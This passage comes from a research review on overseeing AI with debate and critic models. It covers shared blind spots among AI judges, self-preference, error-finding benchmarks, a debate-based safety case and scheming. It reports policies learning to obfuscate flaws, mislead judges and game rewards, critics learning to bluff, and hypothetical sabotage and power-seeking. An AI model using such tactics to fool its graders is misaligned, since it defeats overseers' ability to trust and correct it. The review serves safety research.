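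Experiments on trained models have found related behaviour. Wen and colleagues' policy learned to write tangled programs whose bugs people missed, but nobody tested whether a capable critic could have found the bugs. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy misled its judge about the secretary's letters by relying on an assumption that a critic could easily have pointed out. The critics in that experiment also learned to raise unfounded objections, which is a different failure from obfuscation, where the argument does contain an error.

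In the closest result, Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to recognise wrong solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. Obfuscation would produce this pattern, but so would noisy verdicts. Solutions to competition problems are also short enough to write out in full, so a policy has less opportunity to hide an error in them than in a long research report or a large program.

Guan and Hou suggest testing obfuscation directly, with deep debates that contain hidden flaws and claims that are much harder to check than to make. To distinguish obfuscation from other failures, researchers would need to record both how likely the critic thinks it is that a solution is wrong and whether the critic can identify the error. If training produced more and more wrong solutions in which critics suspected an error but could not find it, even with extra time, that would be good evidence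 that the policy had learned to obfuscate.

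## Critics that miss the same errors as the policy

A critic that is a copy of the policy, or that learned from similar data, may miss flaws that are easy to find for someone who knows what to look for. These differ from the flaw in an obfuscated argument, which nobody can feasibly locate. Suppose the policy never learned that a result in one subgroup of patients is weak evidence when the researchers looked at many subgroups. It would overstate the blood-pressure finding without aiming to mislead, and a critic copied from it would probably not object. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used one model for both roles in their debate training, so the concern applies to some of the most encouraging results for critics.

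A critic might miss the same error as the policy because it lacks the information needed to recognise it. Rewarding the critic for finding errors would then do little good, because that information has to come from outside. Or the critic might detect the error but leave it out of its critique, as seemed to happen when Saunders and colleagues' models critiqued summaries. A better prompt or reward could be enough to fix that. The critic might also rate work more highly when it resembles its own, and leave out a flaw that it would report in another model's work. A different critic would then help even if it had no more information. These causes are hard to tell apart in practice, because the critic approves wrong work in each case.

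### Adding more critics

A simple invented model shows how much extra critics can do. Suppose a share s of the policy's flaws is invisible to every critic, and each critic misses any other flaw with probability m, independently of the rest. The share of flaws that all k critics miss is

s + (1 − s)·mᵏ.

The table uses s = 0.2 and m = 0.4. The values in the last two columns hold if the judge accepts work when no critic objects, critics never object to correct work, and honest attempts succeed half the time. The reward edge is for a policy whose work always passes because it contains only flaws that no critic can see.

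| Critics (invented) | Flaws missed | Shared flaws among those missed | Honest attempt earns | Reward edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 38% | 0.76 | +0.24 |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 0.63 | +0.37 |
| 10 | 20% | Nearly 100% | 0.60 | +0.40 |

Going from one critic to three halves the share of flaws that get through, but going from three to ten helps little. Extra critics catch more honest failures but don't lower the grades of work built around a shared blind spot. That work's advantage over honest work therefore grows, even though the grades become more accurate.

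Training would then push the policy towards the shared flaws. If the next batch of wrong solutions had the same mix of flaws as those that got past all three critics in the first batch, the critics would miss 81 percent of them instead of 25 percent. Real training would change the mix more gradually, but a developer who had tested the critics only on the first batch would still be relying on the 25 percent figure.

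Real critics also object to correct work. If each did so 10 percent of the time, independently, and one objection were enough for rejection, three critics would reject 27 percent of correct solutions and ten would reject 65 percent. Requiring two of three critics to object would reduce the 27 percent to about 3 percent, but the critics would then let through 48 percent of flaws, hardly better than a single critic.

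### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions). When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time on Helm, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the wrong options, and 42 percent of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

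These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the share of a policy's errors that a critic would miss. If a critic were wrong on half of the questions the policy got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, it would share 30 percent of the policy's errors. Random choice is also a low baseline, because writers of multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers.

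Choosing a critic from a different company than the policy offers only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for the company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

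Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this overlap affects verdicts. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right would agree on about 65 percent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

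Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

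Goel and colleagues could not change a model's similarity while keeping its ability fixed, so they did not establish that similarity caused the higher scores. They also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared errors may still fall, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch with another model.

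There are very few questions that every model gets wrong, however. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found only 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones rather than from shared errors. When the models disagreed, a grader without an answer key would not have known which one to believe.

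### Judges that favour work like their own

Some judges give their own work higher marks than it deserves, a tendency called self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that it was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating quality from bias.

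*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was right, the largest Qwen model was correct about 97 percent of the times it chose its own. But in the few cases where its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time.

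The 86 percent figure does not establish favouritism, because a model that gets 12 as its own answer will prefer a solution ending in 12 whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues also found that judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, so some of the judges that missed the error were capable of catching it.

A stricter test compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) did this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using requirements that a program could check. On 5,685 tests of code, the ratio of the judge's error rate on its own failures to its error rate on the other models' failures was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, it was clearly above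 1 for only two.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on the code, but it gave the right verdict 97 percent of the time, so the ratio compares two small error rates. Some of the excess also came from difficulty. When Pombal and colleagues compared only problems of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. Matching for difficulty does not rule out missing knowledge as a cause, because a model that misunderstood its program when writing it may misunderstand it in the same way when checking it.

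A judge can favour its own answers even when the author's name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them, and each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgements did this. The researchers describe this as an affinity for a certain kind of output. A critic copied from the policy could have the same affinity.

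### Judges of different designs

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges that work differently make different mistakes. They compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing anything. The comparison covered 5,003 judgements, each about whether, or how well, a piece of work that people had already judged met one criterion in a scoring guide.

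When the decision model Jev gave a wrong verdict with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3 percent, based on how often the language models made that mistake on similar items. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Neither more reasoning nor more expensive language models removed the overlap with either decision model.

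The 96 percent comes from 84 errors, the twelve on which Jev was most confident in each of seven sets of graded work. Across all of Jev's errors on these sets, the language models repeated the mistake more often than expected, by 19 to 34 points on six sets and by 9 points on the seventh. Many of the 84 errors were also debatable. Several people had rated the work in 72 of these cases, and they disagreed in 62 of those.

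On average, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did on six of the seven sets, so many of the shared errors probably withheld reward from good work instead of granting it to bad work. Such errors can still increase the reward edge by lowering the reward for honest attempts, but they are not direct evidence that convincing but wrong work gets through.

### Problems beyond the judges' ability

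In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the right final answer by guessing, numerical search or another shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. Such solutions match the answer key, so a developer who cares about the reasoning has to rely on a judge.

Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three AI judges from different companies also checked the solutions for shortcuts, and no judge voted on its own solutions. The panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts the experts confirmed (39 percent) and flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17 percent). It missed 24 percent of the shortcuts in mathematics and 56 percent in chemistry.

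The researchers deliberately included many solutions that an earlier AI auditor had flagged, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common shortcuts are. This selection favours shortcuts that an AI judge can notice, so the panel would probably miss more than 39 percent of them in an ordinary sample. The clean solutions also included more suspicious-looking ones than usual, so the 17 percent figure is probably too high.

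Catching many of the missed shortcuts required a judge to redo difficult work. One solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, and the early auditor accepted it. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. In another solution, a model had to identify a thallium compound that was 81 percent metal by mass. The model recalled one candidate and checked that it fitted, but never calculated the percentages for two rivals. A judge who could not calculate them would have trouble telling this from a proper identification.

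Voting did not solve this. When Ren and colleagues replaced one panel member with a weaker model, the panel agreed less with the experts. The researchers concluded that the remaining errors were not random, so voting would not average them out. The panel found shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems and 37.4 percent of solutions to the hardest ones, so a policy is most likely to take shortcuts on the problems where judges are least able to notice them.

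### Where independent information could come from

A critic with the policy's weaknesses can still be useful, because recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics caught many errors in solutions written by copies of themselves. But this advantage depends on the critic's ability. Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on three kinds of task.

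An adversarial reward can also bring out knowledge that the policy did not use, because it rewards the critic for checking assumptions that the policy did not check. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic kept the judge reliable for longer even though it shared the policy's weights. Shared blind spots may explain part of the remaining gap between that policy and one trained with the answer key, but a noisy judge or slower training may also explain it. Repeating the experiment with an equally capable critic from another developer would help separate these explanations.

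Rewards cannot elicit knowledge that a critic lacks, but tools can supply it. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey studies in which models correct their own work. They report that correction works less well when the critic shares the author's blind spots, and that test results, search results and code output can help. A critic can still misunderstand why a test failed, and many kinds of work have no reliable test. Ren and colleagues also expect judges to need tools and web access to catch more shortcuts, but they did not test this.

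There is only limited evidence that mixing model families helps. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Rao and Callison-Burch found that juries were not reliably better than the best single judge. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJURY* (2026), juries of three small models improved accuracy by only 0.06 points, though those judges could see the reference answer and so had less need to draw on each other's knowledge. Other models are also not always stricter than the model that wrote the solution. In one test by Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged 35 percent of its own solutions as shortcuts, while the other two judges flagged only 22 percent of them.

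Some evidence from training suggests that it helps when models make different errors. Goel and colleagues had smaller models label examples and trained larger models on those labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model in a pair improved more on tasks where the two models had made fewer of the same errors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The larger models learned directly from the labels, so the experiment did not test whether grades are harder for a policy to exploit when the critic makes different errors from the policy.

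A developer could choose critics by measuring how often they miss the same errors in the policy's work. In the invented model, two critics who each miss 52 percent of flaws would both miss 27 percent if their misses were independent, but 33 percent if a fifth of all flaws were invisible to both. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take roughly 250 confirmed errors. With ten critics the difference would be obvious, because all ten would miss about 0.1 percent of flaws in the first case and 20 percent in the second. People or tools would have to find the errors in a random sample of the policy's work, because a sample of work that the critics had flagged would leave out the errors they all miss. The developer would also have to repeat the test during training, as the policy's errors change.

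## Research and other work with no answer key

Most experiments on debate and critique use problems with known answers, because researchers need the answers to count the judge's mistakes. Research papers, long reports and advice have no answer key and are also harder to grade.

One reason is that they are judged on several qualities, so good writing can make up for a weak conclusion in the total score. A flaw can also be an omission. The blood-pressure summary could leave out the result for the whole sample even if every sentence in it were true, and checking the sentences one by one would not reveal the omission.

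Competent judges also disagree. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, and it repeated the experiment in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the variation in scores was subjective and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

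A critic can always object to something. In a mathematics debate, the judge can ignore an objection that does not change the final answer. But nearly every research paper has a small sample, an untested assumption or a missing comparison, so the judge has to decide how much a true objection matters. A critic rewarded for lowering grades could get good work marked down using only true objections.

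### Two papers written by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent. Each submission's authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit and a separate computing budget.

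The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, although a quick reader would have found much to approve of. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments, fixed almost every technical failure themselves and supplied code to reproduce their results.

The reviewer of the persona paper objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main traits it studied, and that one of its measures might be circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents had also rejected promising ideas after tests too small to detect a real effect, then presented the negative results as findings. A judge could check every number in these papers and miss these problems, because recognising that a test was unfair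 or too weak requires knowledge of the subject.

The separate scores also show how combining them into one reward could mislead. The persona paper got 2 out of 4 for quality, 1 for clarity, 2 for significance and 3 for originality, an average of 2. Perfectly clear writing would have raised the average to 2.75, even if the conclusions still did not follow from the evidence.

The agents' critics included three outside reviewing tools and a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. These critics raised many of the human reviewers' objections but mixed them with numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning their studies. One human reviewer found the result "dense and heavily hedged". A policy rewarded for surviving criticism might learn to hedge in the same way, since a claim with enough caveats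 gives a critic little to attack.

The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, so this result doesn't show good judgement.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with a different model and different agent software had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so these were honest failures rather than work designed to convince. They still matter for the reward edge, because a policy whose honest attempts almost never succeed gives up little reward by aiming to convince instead.

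### AI feedback to conference reviewers

An AI assistant can also give reviewers feedback on their reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. They randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews for feedback. The system flagged vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms of the paper, and reviewers could ignore its advice.

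Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, so that figure overstates the benefit for a typical reviewer. Authors also wrote longer replies, by about 6 percent, to reviewers selected for feedback.

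The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown better decisions, because nobody had an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. The trial is good evidence that AI feedback can make criticism more specific, but it did not test whether the criticism was right. A specific but mistaken objection may be more persuasive than a vague one.

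### Finding errors in scientific papers

Several benchmarks test whether AI systems can find errors in papers. SPOT, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), contains 91 errors from 83 papers. Each error had led to a correction or retraction, and the papers' own authors had admitted it. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's mathematical errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) instead planted errors in papers.

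| Study | Errors | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in ten fields | OpenAI's o3 | 21.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted errors in astrophysics | Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted errors in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |
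| Litvak | 100 planted errors in psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

AI systems have clearly improved at this, but the rise from 21.1 to 89.7 percent overstates the improvement. Jayaram and colleagues used only errors in equations and proofs, and their grader accepted any equivalent description of an error. In the original study, o3 had already found 62.6 percent of equation and proof errors in at least one of four attempts. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, found 55.2 percent of the 29 errors under the more generous grading. Google's tool found more by dividing each paper into parts and using more computation on the difficult ones.

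These scores don't measure the harm done by false objections. In the original study, only 6.1 percent of o3's objections matched a known error. Google also offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences. More than 90 percent of those who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56 percent at one conference and 65 percent at the other considered it mostly or entirely factual. An author can ignore the tool's mistakes and still benefit from it, but a judge who believes them will reward good work less.

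GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers, but it wrote 512 comments to do so, about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. Zubeldia and colleagues checked complaints about unaltered papers and found false-positive rates below 10 percent for most systems. However, they counted only clear claims of error and left out points open to interpretation, which a critic can always raise about open-ended work.

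Omissions were the hardest errors to find. Together, the systems in Litvak's study caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no system flagged the problem.

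AI systems can also quote evidence accurately but misjudge its importance. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), three AI tools sorted 102 articles by whether they discussed a weather phenomenon called the Spanish plume in substance or only mentioned it in passing. All the quotations from Codex and Claude, two of the tools, were genuine, but Codex classified 79 percent of the passing mentions as substantial, and Claude, the best of the three, did so for 40 percent. A judge who checked only the quotations would have missed these mistakes.

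### Training on open-ended work

Developers already train models on open-ended tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI did this by having a model grade its own work. The model wrote several responses to a request, compared them in pairs against scoring guides, and ranked them. Some guides set general standards, others were meant to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote the rest for particular kinds of request. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website gives writing a research report as an example of work that a program cannot easily check.

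Moonshot kept updating the critic during training, using tasks with checkable answers. It expected a critic that got better at judging mathematics and code to get better at judging other work too. The updates mean the policy isn't trained against a fixed critic, but skill at spotting a wrong calculation may not help a critic notice that a report leaves out its most important evidence. The critic is also the same model as the policy, so the two probably share blind spots. Because the reward comes from a ranking, the most convincing response in a group does well even if all the responses have the same serious flaw.

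In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on users' votes. It also won 85 percent of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. These results are evidence that people and AI judges liked its responses, which is what the training rewarded, but they do not measure whether its reports were sound.

A high score from a separate AI judge can even come from deceiving it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models as judges, some that reasoned before giving a score and some that did not. The judges learned to imitate scores from a stronger model, which later graded the policies trained with those judges. On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds of judge agreed with the stronger model almost equally well.

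Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned more and more reward from their own judge but lower scores from the stronger model. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with the stronger model too, but they had learned to write responses that misled AI judges. The same tactic worked on Arena-Hard, where a small policy ranked above much more capable models in creative writing. The researchers discovered the tactic by reading the responses, as the scores alone looked excellent. A good Arena-Hard score therefore cannot rule out that Kimi K2 did the same, though this result is not evidence that it did.

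Debate might expose convincing but wrong responses in work with no answer key, but the main training experiments have not tested this. They all used mathematics problems or reading questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues name open-ended research and value judgements among the tasks for which people most need methods like debate. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, call it a hypothesis that their results would carry over to such work.

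### Measuring the reward edge without an answer key

A developer can record rewards without an answer key, but measuring the reward edge takes examples of work known to be convincing and bad.

A developer could, for example, take a sound report, alter it so that its conclusion no longer follows, and have the judge grade both versions with and without a critic. The scores below are invented.

| Grader | Sound report | Report with planted flaw | Policy's honest attempts (average) | Edge |
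|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 | +1.1 |
| Judge with critic | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | +0.3 |

The critic raises the penalty for the flaw from 0.4 to 1.5 points, but it also lowers the scores of honest attempts. A policy able to write something like the flawed report would therefore still score higher with it than with an honest attempt. Testing only the sound and flawed versions would not reveal this.

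The main weakness of planted flaws is that people or models choose them in advance, whereas a policy in training would search for whatever the judge and critic miss. Planted flaws therefore probably make the edge look smaller than it would become. They can also be too easy to find. AI systems found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, and Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had to avoid leaving signs of editing that would reveal the errors in *FLAWS*, a benchmark of 713 errors that undermine a paper's main claims. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a method that tests a reward on counterexamples before training, repairs it and retests it on the accumulated cases. The reward then stays fixed while in use, so a policy could keep exploiting any weakness the tests missed.

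Expert panels can judge the policy's actual work, including flaws that nobody thought to plant. A developer could give experts a sample of highly rewarded reports, with enough time to examine them, and count how often they judge the work bad. But experts disagree, which makes the estimate noisy. Suppose half of the variation in one panel's scores reflects the work and half reflects that panel's tastes. If panels' tastes are independent, averaging k panels reduces the share due to taste to 1/(k + 1). Three panels would cut it to a quarter and nine to a tenth, but Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time for each review. Averaging also doesn't remove preferences that all the experts share, such as a liking for familiar methods.

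A developer can also check part of the work mechanically, by proving a theorem in Lean or rerunning a calculation. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, giving Claude tools to run code and look things up raised its detection of planted numerical errors from 79 to 91 percent and of mathematical errors from 55 to 71 percent. Its detection of general problems, such as contradictions between a paper's methods and results, did not improve. A policy rewarded partly for passing such checks could get its calculations right and still mislead through its choice of question or comparison. Someone also has to translate the paper's claims into a form a program can check, and the translation may be wrong. Complaints about mathematics were the main source of false positives in the same study, even though some of the systems used computer algebra.

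Good writing has less influence on later replication, because other researchers repeat the study and see whether they get the same result. The developer could then compare the rewards for findings that held up and findings that did not. But the results may arrive long after training has finished. A failed replication also doesn't show whether the original was an honest mistake or work built to convince, and a finding can replicate without being worth having. The agent that wrote the persona paper repeated its negative result on models of several sizes, and the authors still rejected the paper. Advice is even harder to test this way, because nobody observes what would have happened if the person had acted differently.

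## Whether accurate grades would produce an honest model

Even if debate or critique stopped work built to convince from earning more reward than an honest attempt, a developer would still have to argue that the trained model was safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote such an argument at the UK AI Security Institute, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Much of the evidence for this one does not exist yet, and the researchers wrote it partly to find out what is missing.

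### An AI research assistant

The sketch describes a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send this copy a question that would take a person a week or two, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre. The sketch focuses on sabotage, in which the agent fakes data, runs misleading experiments or puts false claims in the paper.

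The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. When both debaters play that well, the model's answers are wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the model.
4. The model cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the argument does not depend on why the model gives them.

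### From good play to safe use

Debaters are playing as well as possible when neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy. Training can stall before reaching this point if small changes help neither debater, even though a very different strategy would help one of them. A model that understood its training might also avoid trying certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to guarantee that a model has tried enough strategies, and they call this a major gap.

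The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check the answers directly. The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a judge rule on each one. A real debate follows only one path, but if both debaters play well, its result is evidence of what the full procedure would conclude, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which of them is better. Obfuscated arguments would make the result unreliable as evidence, so the sketch relies on prover–estimator debate, which should stop them from winning. True answers that have only fragile arguments would also lose, which would make the model less useful but not less safe.

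The full procedure would also have to reach true conclusions, and it might not. An experienced researcher may rightly sense that a project is unpromising without being able to defend that view step by step. A false argument could also succeed by using a word in different senses in different branches, because the judge rules on each branch separately. Prover–estimator debate has no rule against this. The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates human verdicts. Its random mistakes should average out over training, but any bias it shares with people, or adds itself, would remain.

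To keep errors rare after training, the company continues to hold debates about the model's answers and actions and regularly updates the model with the same kind of reward. If the model's behaviour drifts, the new grades should correct it.

The fourth claim then depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and an average of ten, or 1 percent, are bad. If sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, a typical run is safe. But the agent could have the same error rate over 100 runs if it made no errors in 98 of them and 500 in each of the other two. The company would therefore have to update the model often enough to catch a cluster of errors early, and keep the agent from coordinating across runs.

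As a further check, a version of the model trained for checking work debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10 percent chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three would be 0.1 percent. Repeating the debate would not help if the model missed the same flaw every time. The researchers also accept that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may not expose one that misleads with true statements. The blood-pressure summary, for example, could mislead by leaving out the main result.

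The argument covers only low-stakes settings, where a few errors do little damage. If a single action could be catastrophic, even a very low error rate might be too high, and retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases in general because researchers tend to use them to justify a finished system instead of to manage risk throughout the system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, because it covers both training and use and sets out requirements for a system that nobody has built.

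### What the experiments have tested

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The game rewards honest answers | Debate gave judges more accurate verdicts in three of five pairs of models tested by Elasky and colleagues, and kept a judge reliable for longer in training by Kenton and colleagues | The same holds for long arguments and for research with no answer key |
| Training finds near-best play | Both players in the DeepMind experiment appeared to stop improving | No very different strategy would do better |
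| The model explores enough | Neither study tested this | All of it |
| Honesty persists in use | Neither study tested this | All of it |
| A few errors are tolerable | Neither study tested this | The company can limit what the model is able to do |

Elasky and colleagues say their study tests a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal of correctness. The DeepMind experiment goes further because it includes training. When Kenton and colleagues paired each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, they saw no clear cycling, in which players keep returning to old strategies that beat the current ones. This is consistent with the players having reached stable strategies. But these opponents probably play alike, so the test could not rule out a much better strategy that neither player had found.

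The trained critic also fits the sketch by Buhl and colleagues poorly. Their sketch requires a game in which both debaters do best by being honest, but the DeepMind critic learned to quibble and sometimes to bluff. Even if a developer discarded the critiques, it would still be using the network that wrote them. The experiment did not test whether learning to bluff affects the network's other work.

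The error rate was also far too high for the fourth claim. At its best, the policy trained with a critic got about a quarter of the held-out problems wrong, and the policy trained on the answer key did only slightly better. Most of the wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes on hard problems, but the sketch treats each one as the worst kind of error. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would contain about 250 errors. The company would have to use the model on easier tasks or teach it to decline the ones it could not do.

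Kenton and colleagues also did not test a model that had acquired a goal of deceiving people, only one with instructions to deceive.

### The same reward for different motives

Buhl and colleagues can set motives aside because their system is constantly graded in a setting where errors do little harm. When those conditions do not hold, it matters why a model does good work.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether models might perform well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith compares models to three engineers who make widgets. The first simply wants to make good widgets, the second wants good performance reviews for their own sake, and the third wants good reviews to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. The second and third correspond to models that game training, which understand how training works and aim at the reward. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it seeks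 reward to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more common, but it does not determine which goal produces that behaviour. If an honest model and one that games the grading do equally good work, the reward does not favour either.

A gamer chooses whichever approach pays more. If it has to use one approach on every problem, its advantage over an equally capable honest model is therefore

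max(edge, 0).

In the first section's invented example, an honest attempt earned 0.60 without any aid and work built to convince earned 0.70, so a gamer earned 0.10 more than an honest model. With the good critic, an honest attempt earned 0.525 and work built to convince earned 0.45. A gamer would then switch to honest work and earn 0.525, the same as an honest model. Its behavior would improve, but it would still be aiming for the higher grade.

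Even this equality holds only if the gamer cannot tell which problems it will fail. The judge with the good critic still accepted 45 percent of work built to convince but only 20 percent of honest failures. Suppose the gamer can recognise in advance the half of the problems that it cannot solve. It could do honest work on the rest and aim to convince on those, which would earn

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65.

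That is more than the honest model's 0.525, although the average edge is negative. The advantage would disappear completely only if the judge were no more likely to accept work built to convince than an honest failure on problems the model knows it can't solve.

### How much gaming comes from graders' errors?

If gaming arises mainly from graders' errors, accurate grades could help a great deal because they would stop rewarding deception. The policy would also get less practice at misleading people.

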